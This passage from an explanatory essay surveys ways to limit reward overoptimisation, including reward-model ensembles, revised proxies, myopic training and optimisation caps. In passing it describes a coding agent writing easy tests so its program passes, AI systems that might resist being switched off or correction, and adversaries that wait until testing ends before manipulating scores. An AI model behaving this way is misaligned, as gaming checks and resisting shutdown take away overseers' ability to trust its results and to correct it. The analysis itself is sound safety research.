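| Exploits an error in all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

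Of the first two answers, the mean ranks the exploit higher, while the two pessimistic rules rank the good answer higher. But all three rules rank the third answer highest, because the models agree on it. Neth similarly argues that a set of proxies can still miss something important if nobody can measure it.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold reward model as the true objective. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule showed any overoptimisation, but taking the mean led to overoptimisation when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules did at least as well as a single reward model at every strength of KL penalty. They reduced overoptimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty. The findings held for larger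 models and datasets.

Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a single network with three output layers, or heads. It reached about the same gold scores as an ensemble of three full models, even though the heads share almost all of their weights and so might also share more errors. The network needed one pass over the training data, compared with three for each full model.

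These results are encouraging, but experiments with a gold model can't show whether ensembles catch errors that human judges and all the reward models share.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a designer can reach the true optimum with a series of incomplete proxies. At each stage, the designer works out each feature's sensitivity, which is the true value of spending one more unit of budget on it. The next proxy contains only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the other features have to stay constant.

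In the earlier recommender system example, the squares of four features can add up to at most 100, and the true value is the sum of the features. Here a feature's sensitivity is highest when its level is lowest. The starting levels below are invented.

| Features in the latest proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
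| Revenue and well-being | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6.4 | 19.4 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy leaves out half of what matters, yet the system reaches the best possible state in three stages.

Neth objects that the method assumes away the reason for using a proxy. The first proxy includes well-being, which the designers had left out because they couldn't measure it. They must also measure the true value to calculate the sensitivities. They have to hold unmeasured features constant while the system optimises, and the proof relies on Compactness, a condition Neth considers too strong.

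Neth's own suggestion is to stop optimising when the true value starts to fall, then try to build a better proxy before continuing. This requires less information, because the designers need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, not by how much. But it doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best state or even improve on the starting point. It could also make them stop too soon if the true value falls at first and then recovers.

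The method also assumes that its users can stop optimising. Neth notes that institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep optimising a failing proxy, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. Even so, Neth considers it more tractable to ensure that a system allows itself to be switched off than to build the best proxy for every state.

### Limiting how far ahead a system plans

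*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a general limit on optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it would weaken good planning along with bad. It describes a narrower alternative called myopic training, in which the system learns only from results within a short time horizon.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the whole sequence when the program passes, so the agent can learn to write easy tests. Under myopic training, the agent's reward for writing the tests depends only on a reviewer's opinion of them, so writing easy tests helps only if the reviewer approves of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step reward hacks.

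The method doesn't prevent an exploit that fools the reviewer in a single step. It also gives up good long-term plans whose early steps the reviewer doesn't recognise as useful.

### Forgone gains and pressure to continue

Every limit on optimisation gives up some gains when the proxy is better than the designers feared, as happened with Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. Designers could avoid most of this loss if they could locate the peak of the true objective, but locating it requires many human judgements.

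Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, discussed earlier, peaked at about 147 draws. Its gold score falls from 1 at the peak to 0.94 at about 1,400 draws. If individual human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, measuring this fall with a standard error half its size takes about 2,000 ratings at each setting. The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping slightly late would do little harm here. Stopping late would be more dangerous if the true value dropped abruptly, as it did for the traffic agents with larger networks.

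Tests under weak optimisation may also miss the worst problems. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the four Goodhart effects tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, from regressional to adversarial. Adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a score, and those that arise inside the system appear only once the optimisation is powerful enough.

Competition can push developers past the peak even when they know where it is. In Gans's example, going from four draws to 100 raises the expected proxy score slightly but cuts acceptability by almost half. If customers can see only the proxy, perhaps as a benchmark score, a developer who stops at four draws will look worse than a rival who continues.

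### A general limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues propose a limit on the optimisation of all general-purpose AI systems. They point out that the objective doesn't fully capture what the developers want, and that training doesn't produce a model that exactly satisfies the objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite. They argue that since nobody can tell in advance when these errors will make further optimisation harmful, developers should stop early enough to leave a safety margin. Alternatively, developers could restrict the size of models so that optimisation can't go beyond a certain point.

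Maier and colleagues' case depends on the harm being irreversible. They expect strong optimisation to favour systems that protect themselves, gain resources and resist correction, since these help with almost any goal. If developers lost control of such a system, they couldn't follow Neth's advice to stop when things got worse. The risk of losing control is a better reason to fix a limit in advance than uncertainty alone, because people could recover from a mistake they could still correct. But Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers, including David Thorstad, question whether capable systems would inevitably develop these tendencies.

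The proposal also gives no way to set the limit. Unless someone can locate the point where optimisation becomes harmful, nobody can tell how much margin a limit leaves or whether current systems have already passed that point. A regulator could still choose a cautious figure, as with other poorly understood risks, but the argument gives no reason to prefer one figure over another.

Measures of optimisation strength can conflict, so it is also unclear which one a limit should apply to. A developer who kept to a cap on training could still draw more samples from the finished model and select among them. A cap on model size might be counterproductive if it covered reward models, because Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell.

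Finally, training error can sometimes be protective. The translation systems that Stahlberg and Byrne studied worked well partly because their search missed the proxy's global optimum. Developers often leave this kind of error in place to save computing time, so they already limit optimisation, though they don't choose the limit for safety.
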